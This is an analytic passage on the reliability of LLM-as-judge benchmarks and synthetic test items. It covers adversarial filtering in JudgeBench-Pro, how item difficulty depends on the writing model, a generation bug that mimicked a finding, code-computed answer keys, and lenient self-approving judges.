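Lai and colleagues used ten of the biases to build a harder version of JudgeBench. They made ten versions of each of the original 620 pairs and kept only those that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders, a form of adversarial filtering. This reduced 6,200 pairs to 1,341. Four researchers then reviewed the pairs and removed 163 in which both answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178.

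Those 163 pairs are 12% of the pairs the filter had kept. In an earlier check, a language model found matching answers in 8.5% of rewritten pairs that had not been through the filter. The two checks aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if filtering concentrates items with bad answer keys.

The table shows the error rates of five judges. Guessing would give 50%.

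| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The error rate rose by 25.9 points on average, and three of the five judges did worse than chance. The ten biases originally came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, so a search that takes little compute can find weaknesses that much larger models share.

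The rise doesn't measure how much these biases affect ordinary judging, because the filter discarded the 78% of rewritten pairs that Qwen3-32B had judged correctly at least once. In the earlier experiments, without this filter, the average rise was only 6.9 points, though those experiments used different judges. Li and colleagues also found that judges differed widely on JudgeBench-Pro. Averaged over three measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 10.9 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 47.0.

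### How hard an item is depends on who wrote it

In JUDGEREVA, 431 items (20.6%) still missed the subtlety target after three rewrites. Of these, 254 were omissions, nearly half of all the omission items. Li and colleagues kept and labeled all 431. When they rechecked seven measures without these items, no judge's score on any measure changed by more than 2.4 points.

One of the researchers read all 431 items whose errors GPT-4o had rated too easy to notice, and confirmed that each contained the planted error. The items that passed the subtlety check needed the same review. If GPT-4o had failed to plant an error in an answer, the check might well have rated that answer highly, because there would have been no error to notice.

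The ratings also aren't comparable across different writers. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the items, using the same instructions and the same subtlety check by GPT-4o. The average rating was almost the same, 3.88 compared with 3.82, but every judge did worse on Claude's versions for every measure tested, by 17.8 points on average. Llama's accuracy on fabricated facts fell by 40 points.

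A statement such as "this judge catches 80% of fabricated facts" is therefore incomplete without the name of the model that fabricated them. Rankings of the judges were more consistent across the two sets, with correlations of 0.84 to 1.00 for every measure except omissions, where the correlation was 0.25. Sonnet 4.5 again came last on omissions, this time on items it had written itself.

A model might also have an advantage when it judges items it wrote. Li and colleagues found no sign of this for GPT-4o, which ranked sixth of the seven judges on the set where it had written most of the items.

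Other studies have found that models are unreliable at setting and labeling difficulty. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems that were supposed to be hard, then labeled 384 of them medium. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for agents that use software tools, had a model rewrite easy items as medium and medium items as hard. Validators unanimously accepted 93.9% of the medium-to-hard rewrites but only 58.1% of the easy-to-medium ones. The paper therefore advises against treating "medium" as a fully calibrated level.

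### Selecting hard items without going in a circle

Most judges in Li and colleagues' study scored above 90% on most kinds of error, which left little room to tell them apart, so the researchers selected 245 items that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong in the original order. This made the differences between judges much larger, but the selection is circular because judges that made more mistakes had more of their own failures in the set. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fabricated facts fell from 67% on the full set to 12.5% on the selected items. The selection also raised the share of fabricated facts from a quarter of the items to 62%.

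The smaller set that Gemini 2.5 Pro made harder was meant to avoid this problem, because no judge's mistakes affected which items went into it. Gemini tried to make about 288 items harder and succeeded with 139. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came first, with 76.3%, and GPT-4o-mini still came last, with 51.1%, so the broad ranking didn't depend on the circular selection. Sonnet had trailed Haiku on omissions by 11 points on the selected items, but that gap disappeared on this set. The set isn't fully independent of the judges, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of them and came third.

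*RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance without human labels, and estimates the difficulty of each pair from the verdicts of 21 judges. It then does the opposite of adversarial filtering and removes the hardest pairs, because a human audit and a separate training experiment both found many faulty items among them. This should make the answer keys more reliable, but it probably also removes some sound items that only the best judges could get right.

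### A generation fault that looked like a discovery

A fault in the generator can also produce a convincing but false result about judges, as it did in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026). Ballı had a DeepSeek model write wrong answers in Turkish and asked three judges to tell them from correct ones. One judge, GLM-5.2, chose the correct answer 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% on an existing English dataset.

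The gap passed every usual check. It appeared with 50 items and again with 500. GLM's published training data, mostly Chinese and English, seemed to explain it. When a Gemini model wrote the wrong answers instead, GLM scored 100%, so its trouble seemed specific to the original writer.

Ballı then read the items and found that his code had mistakenly applied the five-token limit meant for the judges' verdicts to DeepSeek's answers. The answers averaged two words, and 81% were the start of a polite opening such as "of course". Another 12% repeated the correct answer, so judges could choose correctly on those items only by luck. After the limit was fixed, GLM scored 100%.

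More items and repeated experiments could not reveal the fault, because each new item had it too. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for every combination of writer, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the number a person must read to see at least one faulty item with probability *C* is

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, a reviewer needs to read 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 228 if 2% are. Reading a small sample can therefore rule out a broken pipeline but not an occasional wrong answer key.

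A program can do some of this checking if it also makes the edits. Ballı wrote a script to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences and deliberately made it fail on 20. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20 failures at no cost. This only works for edits a program can specify, such as a changed number or name, and these may be less natural than errors written by a language model.

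### What audits find when code supplies the key

Code can also calculate the answer key for harder problems. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates problems for testing models rather than judges, but its audit is a useful comparison. GPT-5 turns an existing mathematics problem into a question template, with one program that picks values for the template and another that calculates the answer. For example, it can turn "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" into a family of subtraction problems with different names and numbers, or into a harder family in which Alice then buys more apples.

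When the calculation stays the same, the program must reproduce the original problem's known answer. Six auditors with doctoral-level training solved 220 such items from competition mathematics and accepted all of them.

A harder version has no known answer to reproduce, so a judge checks the program's answer. The judge gets five trials, two with the program's answer and three with an altered one, and must be right on at least four. This catches many errors, but the auditors accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 hardened items (75.4%) in the first audit. In some rejected items, the program mishandled a limiting case. Others had a question that could be read two ways, or values that made the problem trivial. After repairs and another audit, 2,187 items were usable.

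For three sources, Cheng and colleagues generated several candidates from each problem and had GPT-5 pick the hardest. Auditors initially accepted 65% of these picks, compared with 72% of candidates from the same sources without this selection, and the rate was lower for all three sources. Harder items seem to be defective more often here too, even though GPT-5 chose them by their apparent difficulty and not by whether a model had failed them.

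### When the pipeline approves its own work

Many pipelines use a model's approval in place of an audit. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, measured how reliable such approval is for school English tests. In their system, a model drafts an item and then criticizes it in the role of a hostile reviewer. A commercial judge scores the result, and its criticisms become rules for later items. In the final run, 97.8% of the 9,074 items written by Claude Opus 4.6 passed.

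Fill-in-the-blank items were the hardest to write because the key has to list every word that a student could correctly enter. In a multiple-choice item, the model makes up all the options and only one has to be right. Rules against wrong entries in the key tended to make the model leave out right ones. In one small series of tests, items with wrong entries fell from eight to three, while items with missing entries rose from two to four.

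Chen and colleagues then had three other judges score 100 items of each type without seeing the first judge's verdicts. These are the shares that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own judge | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100.0% | 99.0% |

Chen and colleagues call their system's judge the most lenient of the four on fill-in-the-blank items, but by their figures Qwen3-235B was more lenient. It accepted almost everything, including most of the items that the system's judge had rejected. The other two judges were much stricter than the system's judge on this format, which was the hardest for the generator. The most common fault they found in items that the system's judge had passed was an incomplete answer key.

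This doesn't establish how many items were bad, since no students or human experts took part. The outside judges also disagreed with one another. Gemini and GPT-5.1 had a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the outside judges and the system's judge was only about 0.13, after adjusting for how rarely that judge rejected items in production. A 97.8% pass rate from a single judge is therefore weak evidence that the answer keys are right, and a test set with wrong keys would penalize judges for correct answers.
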